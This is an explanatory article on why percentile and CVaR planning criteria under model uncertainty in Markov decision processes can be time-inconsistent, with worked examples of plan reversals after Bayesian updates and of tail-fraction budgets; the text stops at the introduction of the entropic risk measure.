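# Time inconsistency of percentile and CVaR criteria under model uncertainty

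## Planning with a probability distribution over models

Planning under model uncertainty means choosing actions without knowing how the environment will respond, as when a doctor sets doses for a patient whose sensitivity to the drug is unknown. The usual mathematical approach gives the decision-maker, or agent, a set of candidate models of the environment and a probability for each. A cautious agent may then judge a plan by its results in the bad models rather than by its average over all of them. Percentile and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) criteria are two common ways to formalize this caution. Under either criterion, a plan that is optimal at the start can stop being optimal by the same criterion once the agent has learned something. Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency, or a failure of dynamic consistency.

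### The decision model

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a starting state, a number of steps $H$, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The return $G$ is the sum of the rewards. Many papers let the process run forever and discount later rewards, but the definitions below stay the same.

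A history $h = s_0a_0s_1a_1\ldots s_t$ records what has happened so far. A plan (mostly called a "policy" in the literature) assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every possible history, so it specifies what to do whatever the agent observes. An agent that knows $T$ and wants the highest expected return can choose its actions using only the present state. If it does not know $T$, the rest of the history also matters because it is evidence about $T$.

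Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the unknown case in the usual Bayesian way. The agent begins with a prior distribution $b_0$ over transition functions. Each candidate transition function is a model $m$. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule gives the model posterior:

$$b_h(m) = \frac{P(h \mid m)\, b_0(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(h \mid m')\, b_0(m')}.$$

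Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability 0.8 in model A and 0.4 in model B, and each model has prior probability 0.5. After one success, the posterior probability of A is $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 2/3$. After one failure, it is $0.5 \times 0.2/(0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6) = 1/4$. The agent's predicted probability of success for the next patient treated rises from 0.6 to 2/3 after a success and falls to 0.5 after a failure.

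The forecast changes only because a single model, unknown but fixed, generates all the observations. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, contrast this with a resampled model, which draws a new transition function from the prior at every step. With resampling, the chance of success in the example would stay at 0.6 whatever had happened before, so the agent would have nothing to learn. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chemotherapy, where the state a patient has reached reveals something about that patient's response to the drug. A doctor can use this to choose the next dose if they assume that the response is fixed, but not if they assume that the patient's biology changes at random between visits.

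An example from Benyamine and colleagues shows how the expected return depends on whether an unknown parameter is drawn once or redrawn at every step. A process earns a reward of 1 at every step it spends in its starting state. At each step it stays there with probability $X$ and otherwise stops for good. The prior on $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is $\tfrac12$. If $X$ is drawn once, the expected return is $2\ln 2$, about 1.386. If $X$ is redrawn at every step, it is 4/3. The ordinary one-step calculation, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, does not recover the value 1.386. It gives $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1.386 \approx 1.347$, which is too low because the calculation treats the starting state after one survival as the same situation as the starting state at the outset, although the survival has made high values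 of $X$ more probable.

The remedy is to count what the agent believes as part of the state. A Bayes-adaptive MDP has states $(s,h)$, the physical state together with the history that determines the posterior, and transition probabilities

$$T^+\big((s,h),a,(s',has')\big) = \sum_m b_h(m)\, T_m(s,a,s').$$

These generalise the forecasts in the treatment example. Every probability in the enlarged process is known, because the state now includes the uncertainty about the model. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), uses counts in place of the history. If the agent's counts for an action (including prior counts) are 3 for one successor state and 1 for another, it assigns the first a probability of 3/4, and each new observation adds one to the matching count. Expected return then obeys an ordinary recursion over the enlarged states, and an agent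 that maximises it will sometimes accept a poor reward now to gain information it can use later. The number of enlarged states reachable from a single starting state can grow as $|S|^t$ after $t$ steps, so only small problems can be solved exactly.

### The percentile criterion and CVaR

Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the expected return of plan $\pi$ in model $m$, the average total reward the plan would earn if $m$ were true. Each plan has one such value per model, so the agent needs a way to combine them into one number. It could average them under the model posterior, but two plans with the same average may differ greatly in how badly they can fail. It could instead take the minimum over some set of plausible models, as planners do in robust MDPs. Critics commonly object that the minimum makes plans too conservative because it ignores how probable the worst model is. This problem is worse with a prior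 that rules nothing out. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the worst-case criterion useless for the Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for unknown transition probabilities, because every transition function stays possible under it however much data the agent collects.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed percentile criteria as a trade-off between the optimistic and the pessimistic view. Their starting point was practical. Designers estimate the parameters of a model from data, and the strategy they then choose often performs quite differently from what they had expected. The percentile criterion asks for the plan with the best guarantee at a stated level of probability:

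$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{m\sim b}\big[J(\pi,m)\ge y\big] \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Here $b$ is the agent's distribution over models and $\alpha$, the tail fraction, is the share of worst cases that the guarantee leaves out. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the agent can be 95 per cent sure, by its own beliefs, that the plan's expected return is at least $y$. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero the criterion approaches the worst case. In finance the same quantity goes by the name of value-at-risk. (Many authors use the letter $\alpha$ for the confidence level, which is $1-\alpha$ here.)

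A guarantee of this kind is silent about the cases it leaves out. Lobo and colleagues object that the percentile criterion can therefore pick over-optimistic plans, with disastrous results in the tail, when the bad models are very bad. CVaR replaces the edge of the tail by its average: it is the mean over the worst $\alpha$ share of cases. For a random quantity $Z$, which may be $J(\pi,m)$ with $m$ drawn from $b$, there are two standard ways to write it. The shortfall form is

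$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{z}\Big( z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[\max(z-Z,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

The expectation on the right is the average amount by which $Z$ falls short of the target $z$. Raising the target by a small amount gains that amount and costs it again, multiplied by $P(Z<z)/\alpha$. The gain exceeds the cost until the target has an $\alpha$ share of the probability below it, and at that point the expression equals the tail average. The reweighting form is

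$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\; E[\xi Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0\le \xi \le \tfrac1\alpha,\;\; E[\xi]=1 .$$

CVaR is also the worst expectation over all distributions whose density relative to the original distribution is at most $1/\alpha$. Suppose an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. The adversary does the most damage by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes to this limit until none is left for the others, which gives the mean of the worst $\alpha$ share. When the outcomes are a finite list of models, the adversary is reweighting the agent's prior.

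Take one plan, five equally probable models and $\alpha = 0.25$.

| Model | Prior probability | Expected return of the plan | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |

The plan's mean return is 3 and its worst case is −10. The return is at least 2 in four of the five models, which have total probability 0.8, and this meets the percentile criterion's requirement. It is at least 5 with probability only 0.6, which is too low, so the percentile value is 2. The worst quarter of the probability consists of all of model 1 and a quarter of model 2, so CVaR, the average return over that quarter, is $(0.2\times(-10) + 0.05\times 2)/0.25 = -7.6$. The shortfall form at $z=2$ gives the same value, $2 - (0.2\times 12)/0.25$, as does the reweighting form with the probabilities in the last column,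 $0.8\times(-10)+0.2\times 2$. If the return in model 1 dropped to −100, the percentile value would still be 2, but CVaR would fall to −79.6.

Only part of Model 2's probability lies in the tail. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes how CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at that value. This matters because planners usually work with a finite sample of models, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, stress the importance of such scenario-based distributions in applications. The percentile value is more sensitive to the choice of definition. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the formula above gives 2, while Rigter and colleagues' definition, which takes the lowest value with cumulative probability of at least $\alpha$, gives −10. The two definitions can differ only when the cumulative probability equals $\alpha$ exactly.

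### Which uncertainty the criterion counts

So far each model has contributed a single number, its expected return, and chance within the model has already averaged out. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty by a pair of thought experiments. Run one fixed plan many times in a single MDP, and the return varies from run to run through chance alone (aleatoric uncertainty). Or draw many MDPs from the posterior, run the plan many times in each, and record only the average for each one. Those averages vary because the agent does not know which MDP is the true one (epistemic uncertainty). Let $\rho_\alpha$ stand for either risk measure, the percentile value or CVaR. A model-only criterion responds to the spread of the averages:

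$$\max_\pi\; \rho_\alpha\big(E[G \mid \pi, m]\big), \qquad m\sim b .$$

A total-return criterion applies the risk measure to the return that the agent actually receives:

$$\max_\pi\; \rho_\alpha\big(G_\pi\big),$$

where the distribution of $G_\pi$ comes from drawing a model from $b$ and then a course of events from that model.

Two gambles show how total-return CVaR and model-only CVaR can differ. One pays 0 or 10 on the toss of a coin known to be fair. The other pays the same amount every time, and the agent considers 0 and 10 equally likely to be that amount. For a single play, both gambles have the same payment distribution, so total-return CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0 for both. Model-only CVaR is 0 for the gamble with the unknown payment but 5 for the coin, because the agent has no uncertainty about the coin's model. In general, a plan's total-return CVaR is never higher than its model-only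 CVaR. Rigter and colleagues explain this in terms of the adversary. Under the total-return criterion, the adversary can change both the prior over models and the probabilities of events within each model, and the limit of $1/\alpha$ applies to the product of the two changes. A model-only adversary has the same limit but can change only the prior.

Delage and Mannor's percentile optimisation is model-only, as is the general framework of Benyamine and colleagues, which yields robust, percentile or CVaR planning depending on the risk measure. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, defend the model-only criterion for applications such as autonomous driving, arguing that the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Rigter and colleagues prefer the total return. In their example, a taxi faces unknown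 traffic conditions, which it can learn about during the day, and red lights and pedestrians, which stay random however much it learns. Very late arrivals usually result from both. The choice between the criteria depends largely on how often the plan will run. Over many runs in one environment, luck tends to average out but the effect of a wrong model does not, which is a reason to prefer the model-only criterion that doesn't apply to a single journey.

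### Static criteria and dynamic consistency

All the criteria above are static, meaning that the agent applies the risk measure once, at the start, to the outcome of the whole plan. A nested criterion applies it again at every step. Under a static criterion, the plan may still react to every observation, and the initial evaluation includes those reactions. But the criterion does not specify how the agent will judge the remainder of the plan when it is halfway through.

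Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, describe consistency informally. A decision-maker solves a problem at the outset and obtains rules for all later steps. At the next step, it poses and solves a new problem starting from there. The sequence of problems is dynamically consistent if the original rules remain optimal in every later problem. This condition has no meaning until the later problems are specified, and Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2019), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, warn that leaving them implicit causes confusion. Their definition, which makes them explicit, is given below, converted from costs to returns and written for histories.

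Let $C_0$ be the criterion at the start, and for every history $h$ let $C_h$ be the criterion the agent uses to compare continuations after $h$. A plan $\pi^*$ that maximises $C_0$ is dynamically consistent with respect to the family $C_h$ if, after every history $h$ that can occur under $\pi^*$, the remainder of $\pi^*$ maximises $C_h$ among all continuations.

The clause "with respect to the family $C_h$" carries much of the weight. For a model-only criterion the obvious family keeps the risk measure and the tail fraction and replaces the prior by the posterior:

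$$C_h(\pi) = \rho_\alpha\big(J_h(\pi,m)\big), \qquad m\sim b_h ,$$

where $J_h$ is the expected reward still to come in model $m$. The rewards already earned are the same for every continuation, and adding a constant to all outcomes raises both the percentile value and CVaR by that constant, so it makes no difference to the ranking whether the agent includes them. Current work takes evaluations of this kind as its basis. In *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), for example, the value of a policy comes from a risk measure applied to the current posterior, and it changes as data update that posterior. An agent that optimises afresh in this way after each observation, always with the same $\alpha$, is a re-planning agent.

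The agent does not have to use that family of criteria. It could let $\alpha$ depend on what it has observed, or it could keep judging each continuation by its contribution to $C_0$. Consistency is trivial in the second case, because a continuation that was better by that standard would have been part of a better plan from the start. The same plan can therefore be consistent with respect to one family and inconsistent with respect to another, so the claim that CVaR is "time-inconsistent" is incomplete unless it specifies the later criterion.

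Pichler and colleagues define consistency as a property of the criteria rather than of a particular plan: if the later criteria rate one continuation at least as highly as another whatever the agent has observed, the earlier criterion must do so too. This guarantees that an optimal plan is dynamically consistent when it is the only optimal plan. If there are several, some may be inconsistent, unless a strict preference later also implies a strict preference earlier. Percentile values and CVaR are prone to ties between plans because an improvement outside the tail may leave them unchanged. A plan can therefore be optimal at the start and still waste reward after some favourable history, and an agent that corrects the waste does no worse by its original criterion. The conflict is more serious when no plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal under the later criterion.

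Consistency also depends on what information the plan can use. In an example from Carpentier and colleagues about managing a stock of goods, a fixed sequence of orders that was optimal when computed needs revision as soon as a disturbance moves the stock away from its predicted level, while a rule that sets each order according to the actual stock does not. The inconsistency comes from the form of the plan, not the objective. Plans that may depend on the whole history, as in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, avoid this kind of inconsistency because they already specify what to do after every observation that could lead the agent to reconsider.

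## How a cautious plan is abandoned after an update

With only three models, a single observation can make a re-planning agent abandon a plan that it chose by the same criterion. The three-model example below uses a tail fraction of 0.05.

### The three-model example

The agent starts with a prior of 0.90 on model A, 0.09 on model B and 0.01 on model C. Its first observation is "clear" if A is true and "warning" if B or C is true. After "clear", the return is 2 whatever the agent does. After "warning", the agent chooses between a safe action, which returns 0 in both B and C, and a risky one, which returns 1 in B and −2 in C.

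| Model | Prior | First observation | Return if safe | Return if risky | Posterior after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | clear | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | warning | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.01 | warning | 0 | −2 | 0.1 |

Each model determines the return, so the model-only and total-return criteria agree. Only two plans need comparing, "safe after a warning" and "risky after a warning", because randomizing between the two actions never beats choosing the better one.

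At the start, both criteria tell the agent to take the risk if a warning comes. Under this risky plan, the worst 5 per cent of the probability consists of all of C and 0.04 of B's 0.09, so CVaR is $(0.01\times(-2)+0.04\times 1)/0.05 = 0.4$. Under the safe plan, the return is 0 throughout the worst 5 per cent, so CVaR is 0. The percentile criterion uses the highest return that a plan reaches with probability at least 0.95. The risky plan returns at least 1 in A and B, which together have probability 0.99, but it returns 2 with probability only 0.90. Its percentile value is therefore 1, against 0 for the safe plan.

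The warning rules out model A, and Bayes' rule gives B a posterior probability of $0.09/0.10 = 0.9$ and C one of 0.1. Since C's probability is now twice the 5 per cent tail, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes lies wholly inside C, and the CVaR of the risky action is −2. Its percentile value is also −2, because a return of 1 has probability 0.9, which is below the required 0.95. The safe action has a value of 0 under both criteria, so the agent takes it.

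The agent knew beforehand that a warning was possible, what its posterior would then be and what each action would bring. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) describes the general problem for planning with a model posterior: under a static risk measure, an optimal policy can become suboptimal one stage later merely because new information has arrived.

Two simpler criteria do not have this trouble in the example.

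| Criterion | Safe plan, at the start | Risky plan, at the start | Safe action, after a warning | Risky action, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1.80 | 1.87 | 0 | 0.7 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −2 |
| Percentile, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Worst case | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

An agent that maximises expected return (CVaR with a tail fraction of 1) chooses the risky action at both times, and one that considers only the worst case (a tail fraction of 0) chooses the safe action at both times. Benyamine and colleagues prove, under conditions given in the next section, that very few criteria besides these two extremes are compatible with ordinary dynamic programming.

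The reversal occurs over a range of values, including 0.05. With CVaR, the risky plan is better at the start for every tail fraction above 0.03, but after the warning the risky action is better only for tail fractions above 0.3. An agent with any fixed tail fraction between these limits plans to take the risk and then refuses it. The limits differ by a factor of ten because the warning has a probability of one tenth. With the percentile criterion, the reversal occurs for values from 0.01 up to, but not including, 0.10.

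This example is adapted from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), a paper on how people and animals plan under risk. The agent knows all the probabilities, so its uncertainty comes from chance and not from ignorance of the model. It evaluates plans by CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.1. In the first state it can go left or right. Going right ends with a return of 2 with probability 0.9, and otherwise leads to a second state with another choice. There, going right gives 0 for certain, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. From the first state, the plan "right, then left" gives −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9, so its CVaR is $(-0.02+0.09)/0.1=0.7$. The plan "right, then right" has a CVaR of 0, so the agent intends to go left if it reaches the second state. But if it gets there and applies CVaR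 afresh at 0.1, left is worth −2 and right is worth 0, so it abandons its plan and goes right.

The arithmetic is almost the same because a known lottery over B and C gives the same distribution of returns as an unknown model with the same probabilities. The three-model example uses a smaller tail fraction because of the percentile criterion. With a tail fraction of 0.1, a return of 2 would have just enough probability to satisfy that criterion, so both plans would score 2 and the agent would have no initial preference to reverse.

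### The tail fraction as a budget

CVaR is the average return over a fixed amount of probability, 0.05 in the example, taken from the worst outcomes. At the start, the agent takes this probability from the lowest returns across all branches. The clear branch returns 2, which is better than anything that can follow a warning, so the full 0.05 comes from the warning branch. That branch has probability 0.10, so the agent initially judges what to do after a warning at a tail fraction of 0.5. With a posterior of 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C, the worst half consists of all of C and 0.4 of B. The CVaR of the risky action at this fraction is $(0.1\times(-2)+0.4\times1)/0.5=0.4$, which is also the value of the whole plan at the outset.

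When the warning arrives, the re-planning agent resets the fraction to 0.05. The warning branch has probability 0.10, so this fraction covers 0.005 of the original probability. The agent set out to guard against the worst one in twenty of all cases, but it is now guarding against the worst one in two hundred, all of which lie in C. Its standard of caution has changed, although the facts, its prior opinions and the stated level of the criterion have not.

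For the percentile criterion, the budget is a permitted failure rate. A plan that aims for a return of 1 may miss it with probability 0.05 overall. Because the plan never misses after "clear", it may miss with probability up to 0.5 after a warning, and the risky action misses with probability only 0.1. An agent that re-plans after the warning applies the 0.05 limit to that case alone, and the risky action exceeds it.

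The way the fraction moves in general follows from the reweighting form of CVaR. Let $h$ run over the histories that are possible after the next observation, and let $G$ be the return of a given plan. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_{\xi}\sum_h P(h)\,\xi(h)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(h)}(G\mid h),$$

where the minimum is over weights with $0\le\xi(h)\le 1/\alpha$ and $\sum_h P(h)\xi(h)=1$. The imagined adversary first decides by what factor to raise or lower the probability of each branch. Whatever power it has not used up, it can use inside the branch. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, treat $1/\alpha$ as a budget for such changes and state the rule for the next step: the new tail fraction is the old one times the factor that the adversary applied to the branch that occurred,

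$$\alpha_h=\alpha\,\xi(h).$$

The appendix of *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives the same split by rewriting the adversary's choice over outcomes as a choice over branches, followed by a choice within each branch. In the three-model example, the adversary multiplies the probability of a warning by 10, from 0.1 to 1, and reduces the probability of "clear" to 0. The resulting fractions are $0.05\times10=0.5$ for the warning and 0 for "clear".

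Since $\xi(h)$ can range from 0 to $1/\alpha$, the fraction $\alpha_h$ can range from 0 to 1. The factors average to one, so the new fractions average to the old one, $\sum_h P(h)\,\alpha_h=\alpha$, and more tolerance of risk in one branch requires less in another. In Gagne and Dayan's two-stage problem, the second state has probability 0.1, equal to the tail fraction. The tail therefore covers the whole state, and the fraction there becomes 1. The plan to go left is then based on the plain average of the outcomes in that state, $0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-2)=0.7$.

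The adversary's factors are not always obvious. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, show how to obtain the fraction directly from the distribution of returns. Let $\lambda$ be the threshold at which the tail ends, as seen from the start: the smallest return such that the probability of doing no better is at least $\alpha$. When no single return has positive probability, the fraction after a history is simply the chance, given that history, that the final return will lie at or below the threshold. With ties at the threshold, the tail contains only part of the tied cases, and the formula becomes

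$$\alpha_h=P(G<\lambda\mid h)+P(G=\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\alpha-P(G<\lambda)}{P(G=\lambda)}.$$

For the risky plan, $\lambda$ is 1. After a warning, the return is below 1 with probability 0.1 and exactly 1 with probability 0.9. The tail includes only a share $(0.05-0.01)/0.09 = 4/9$ of the probability at exactly 1, so the sum is $0.1+\frac{4}{9}\times 0.9=0.5$. After "clear", both terms are zero.

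In most problems the tail is spread over several branches. Moghimi and Ku work through a process whose first step leads to one state with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4. A tail fraction of 0.4 at the start becomes 0.5 in the first state and 0.25 in the second, and the weighted average is still $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.25=0.4$. They also follow one run of a simulated trading agent trained with a fraction of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.874. After a profitable first trade, the fraction drops to 0.168. Between the fifth and eighth steps, while the agent holds an asset whose price falls from 0.93 to 0.24, the fraction rises from 0.147 to 0.819. It falls to 0.084 when the price recovers and is 0 at the end, when the accumulated return is 0.962. The agent's attitude to risk is constant by the standard it had at the start, though someone watching only its actions might think it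 kept changing.

Good luck therefore makes a committed agent more careful. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, call this an inverted "house money" effect, after the gambler who bets more freely with winnings. In one of their simulations, an agent has to get past a pit of lava to reach a goal. The committed agent passes fairly close to the pit at first and, having survived, keeps farther away from it later. In a simpler problem, an agent follows a path to a reward and has a 5 per cent chance of dying at every step. Death is the worst outcome, so the fraction in that branch rises to 1, which uses up 0.05 of the budget. If the fraction starts at 0.3, it falls to $(0.3-0.05)/0.95$, about 0.26, after the agent survives one step, and to 0.22 after another. An agent that keeps re-planning would still use 0.3. Resetting the fraction therefore makes an agent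 more cautious than its plan after bad news and bolder after good news.

The rule carries over to an unknown environment under the total-return criterion, because a Bayes-adaptive MDP is an MDP with known probabilities. Rigter and colleagues add the fraction as a third part of the state, alongside the history, and update it by the adversary's factor at every step. Under the model-only criterion, the adversary picks one weight for each model before anything happens, and that weight applies to every history the model can produce. The product $\alpha\,\xi(h)$ still limits the adversary's distortion of the posterior after $h$, but the adversary cannot choose the worst distortion separately in every branch. This restriction does not affect the three-model example, because each model there leads to only one observation.

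The fractions are also specific to a plan, because the formula takes the returns of the whole plan as given and works out how the initial criterion weighs each part of it. Moghimi and Ku use the formula only to explain the behaviour of a plan they found by other means.

### Waste in the good branches

After "clear", the initial criterion requires only that the return not fall below the threshold. The adversary gives this branch a weight of 0, so its value does not enter the total. Although a tail fraction of 0 would ordinarily stand for the worst case, the plan therefore does not call for extreme caution here.

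Suppose that after "clear" the agent can either keep its return of 2 or throw half of it away. If it throws half away, the return in A is 1, which equals the threshold. The worst 5 per cent still averages 0.4, and the percentile value is still 1. Both criteria therefore rate a plan that wastes half the return in the most probable model as highly as one that wastes nothing, although its expected return is 0.97 instead of 1.87. A re-planning agent that sees "clear" knows that A is true and keeps the 2. This departs from an optimal plan but loses nothing by the original standard. Switching after a warning, however, reduces the plan's value from 0.4 to 0.

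Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) prove in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* that, in general, once a history has occurred to which the adversary gives no weight, the agent can switch to any continuation that is certain not to end below the threshold without changing the CVaR of the whole plan. In their illustration, which uses costs instead of returns, a favourable branch offers three actions. Two of them keep the total cost at or below the threshold of 10, so the agent may take either. The third can lead to a cost of 20, and the plan's CVaR would no longer be optimal if the agent took it.

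How much expected return a plan gives up depends on how the planner breaks the tie. When the tail fraction is 0, planning methods that track it as part of the state plan for the worst case, which Rigter and colleagues consider unnecessarily conservative. They compared this behaviour with a method that picks the continuation with the highest expected return among those that stay on the right side of the threshold. Each method controlled 20,000 simulated runs of four tasks. In a stock-keeping task with a tail fraction of 0.02, the average profit in the worst 2 per cent of runs was about 13 under both methods, but the average over all runs was 114 with worst-case planning and 150 with the other method. In a betting game with a fraction of 0.2, players began with 5 units. The worst fifth of runs ended with about 8 units under both methods, while the overall average rose from 17 to 24 with the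 better tie-breaking. Most of the difference came from runs with a jackpot, which usually put the player so far ahead that further bets could not bring the result below the threshold. The worst-case planner stopped betting at that point. On simulated drives across Los Angeles, the better tie-breaking saved only about three minutes out of 167.

Strict monotonicity requires that a plan that is never worse than another, and sometimes better, score strictly higher. Moghimi and Ku point out that CVaR lacks this property for every tail fraction below 1. This can also hamper learning, because an algorithm that uses only bad outcomes gets no signal from good ones, a problem called "blindness to success". When they trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, those that maximised CVaR at 0.2 averaged −13.5 in the worst fifth of landings, while those that gave equal weight to CVaR and the expectation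 averaged −2.9. The results varied so much between training runs that the size of this gap means little, but its direction is as expected.

Adding expected return to the criterion removes the waste, because every improvement then raises the score, but with equal weights on CVaR and the expectation, the agent in the three-model example still reverses its choice. At the start, the risky plan scores 1.135 and the safe plan 0.9. After the warning, the risky action scores −0.65 and the safe action 0. The expectation would need about three quarters of the weight for the agent to keep to its plan.

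The percentile criterion ignores how bad the cases inside the tail are, so it also permits needlessly poor actions in the worst branches. If a later observation showed that C is true, the return of 1 would be impossible, and a plan could take any actions from then on and still be optimal.

### The sure-thing principle

The reversal conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Informally, if a person would prefer one option whether they learned that an event had happened or that it had not, they should prefer it before finding out. In the three-model example, the safe plan is better after a warning and exactly as good after "clear", so by the principle it should be at least as good at the start, but both criteria rank it lower.

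The tie after "clear" can be removed by adding a bonus to the safe plan that raises its return after "clear" from 2 to 3. The agent then strictly prefers the safe plan after either observation, by 3 to 2 after "clear" and by 0 to −2 after the other. At the start, the bonus affects neither criterion because it lies outside the tail, so the risky plan still leads by 0.4 to 0 on CVaR and by 1 to 0 on the percentile criterion. Together, the indifference in good branches and the reset of the tail fraction make the agent initially prefer the plan that it will consider worse after either observation.

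Savage's formal version of the principle applies to two options that have the same consequences if a certain event occurs. The preference between them should not depend on those shared consequences. CVaR breaks this rule as well. The safe and risky plans share their return after "clear", and changing that return reverses the preference even though nothing about the situation after a warning changes. With a shared return of 2, the risky plan has the higher CVaR, 0.4 against 0. With a shared return of 0, the worst 5 per cent under the risky plan consists of all of C and 0.04 of A, so its CVaR is $0.01\times(-2)/0.05=-0.4$, which is lower than the safe plan's.

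This happens because the branches share one tail budget. When the clear branch is good, the whole tail falls on the warning branch, and the agent judges its choice there at a tail fraction of 0.5, which favours the risky action. When the clear branch is bad enough to take up some of the tail, the risky plan's fraction after a warning falls to 0.1, and at that level the risky action is worth −2. Expected return doesn't link the branches in this way. It weights each branch by the probability of its observation and sums them, so a better continuation in one branch adds the same amount whatever happens in the others. An agent that re-plans after a warning uses only the posterior, so its new choice cannot depend on what "clear" would have brought, whereas its initial choice does.

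Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, call preferences time inconsistent when a decision-maker considers one prospect riskier than another in every state possible tomorrow but less risky today. Their example has two successive moves, each up or down. The chance of an up move is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same for both moves, and the decision-maker judges each prospect by its expected value under the less favourable of these two models. The choice is between a gamble that loses 100 if the moves differ and nothing if they agree, and a certain loss of 50. Before the first move, the chance that the moves will differ is $2\times0.4\times0.6=0.48$ in both models, so the gamble is worth −48 and is the better choice. After a first move in either direction, one of the models gives a 0.6 chance that the second will differ. The gamble is then worth −60,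 so the decision-maker now prefers the certain loss.

This decision-maker uses no tail fraction and takes the worst case over models, so the worst-case criterion is not always consistent, although it was in the three-model example. In that example each model fixed the outcome, so the model that was worst after the warning was also worst at the start. Here outcomes are still random under each model, and the model that is less favourable after an up move is more favourable after a down move. At the start the decision-maker must evaluate both branches under the same model, so less favourable prospects in one branch are offset by more favourable prospects in the other. After the first move it can assume the worse model for whichever branch it is in.

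## Which criteria avoid the reversal

Expected return produced no reversal in any of the examples so far. The worst-case criterion avoided a reversal in the three-model example but produced one in the two-move example. Few other criteria avoid it, and which ones do depends on whether the criterion includes the randomness within each model. The classical theorems concern criteria applied to the total return.

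### Criteria that decompose over time

Let $\rho(G)$ be the value a risk measure gives to a plan's return at the start, and let $\rho(G\mid h)$ be the value the same measure gives after a history $h$, with the probabilities the agent then holds. Suppose that two plans have equal values after every possible observation. A consistent agent should then value them equally beforehand. Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2019), in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, prove that this requirement holds exactly when the earlier value is a function of the later ones. The proof is short: if equal later values always go with equal earlier values, then the later values determine the earlier one. When the measure values a sure amount at that amount, the function can only be $\rho$ itself, because replacing everything after $h$ by the sure amount $\rho(G\mid h)$ leaves every later value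 unchanged. The condition is therefore

$$\rho(G)=\rho\big(\rho(G\mid h)\big),$$

where the outer $\rho$ treats the later value as random, since $h$ is still unknown. Pichler and colleagues call this property recursivity.

CVaR does not have this property. Gérard and colleagues give an example with four equally likely outcomes, in which the agent first learns whether the outcome is in the first pair or the second. The values below use a tail fraction of 0.5, with costs converted to returns.

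| Plan | Returns, first pair | Returns, second pair | CVaR after learning "first" | CVaR after learning "second" | CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3, −3 | −2, −1 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −1, −3 | −2, −2 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |

The two plans are equally good whatever the agent learns, but plan 2 is better at the start. Since both plans have the same pair of later values, no formula can compute their different starting values, −3 and −2.5, from that pair alone.

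The theorems about which measures are recursive use a few standard properties. A measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the return. It is monotone if a return that is never lower than another never gets a lower value, and translation-invariant if adding a sure amount to the return adds that amount to the value. It is positively homogeneous if multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number. It is concave if a blend of two returns is worth at least the same blend of their values, so that diversifying never hurts. A measure with the last four properties is coherent. Expectation, the worst case and CVaR are coherent, but the percentile value is not, because it is not concave.

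The entropic risk measure is

$$\rho_\beta(G)=\frac1\beta\,\log E\big[e^{\beta G}\big].$$

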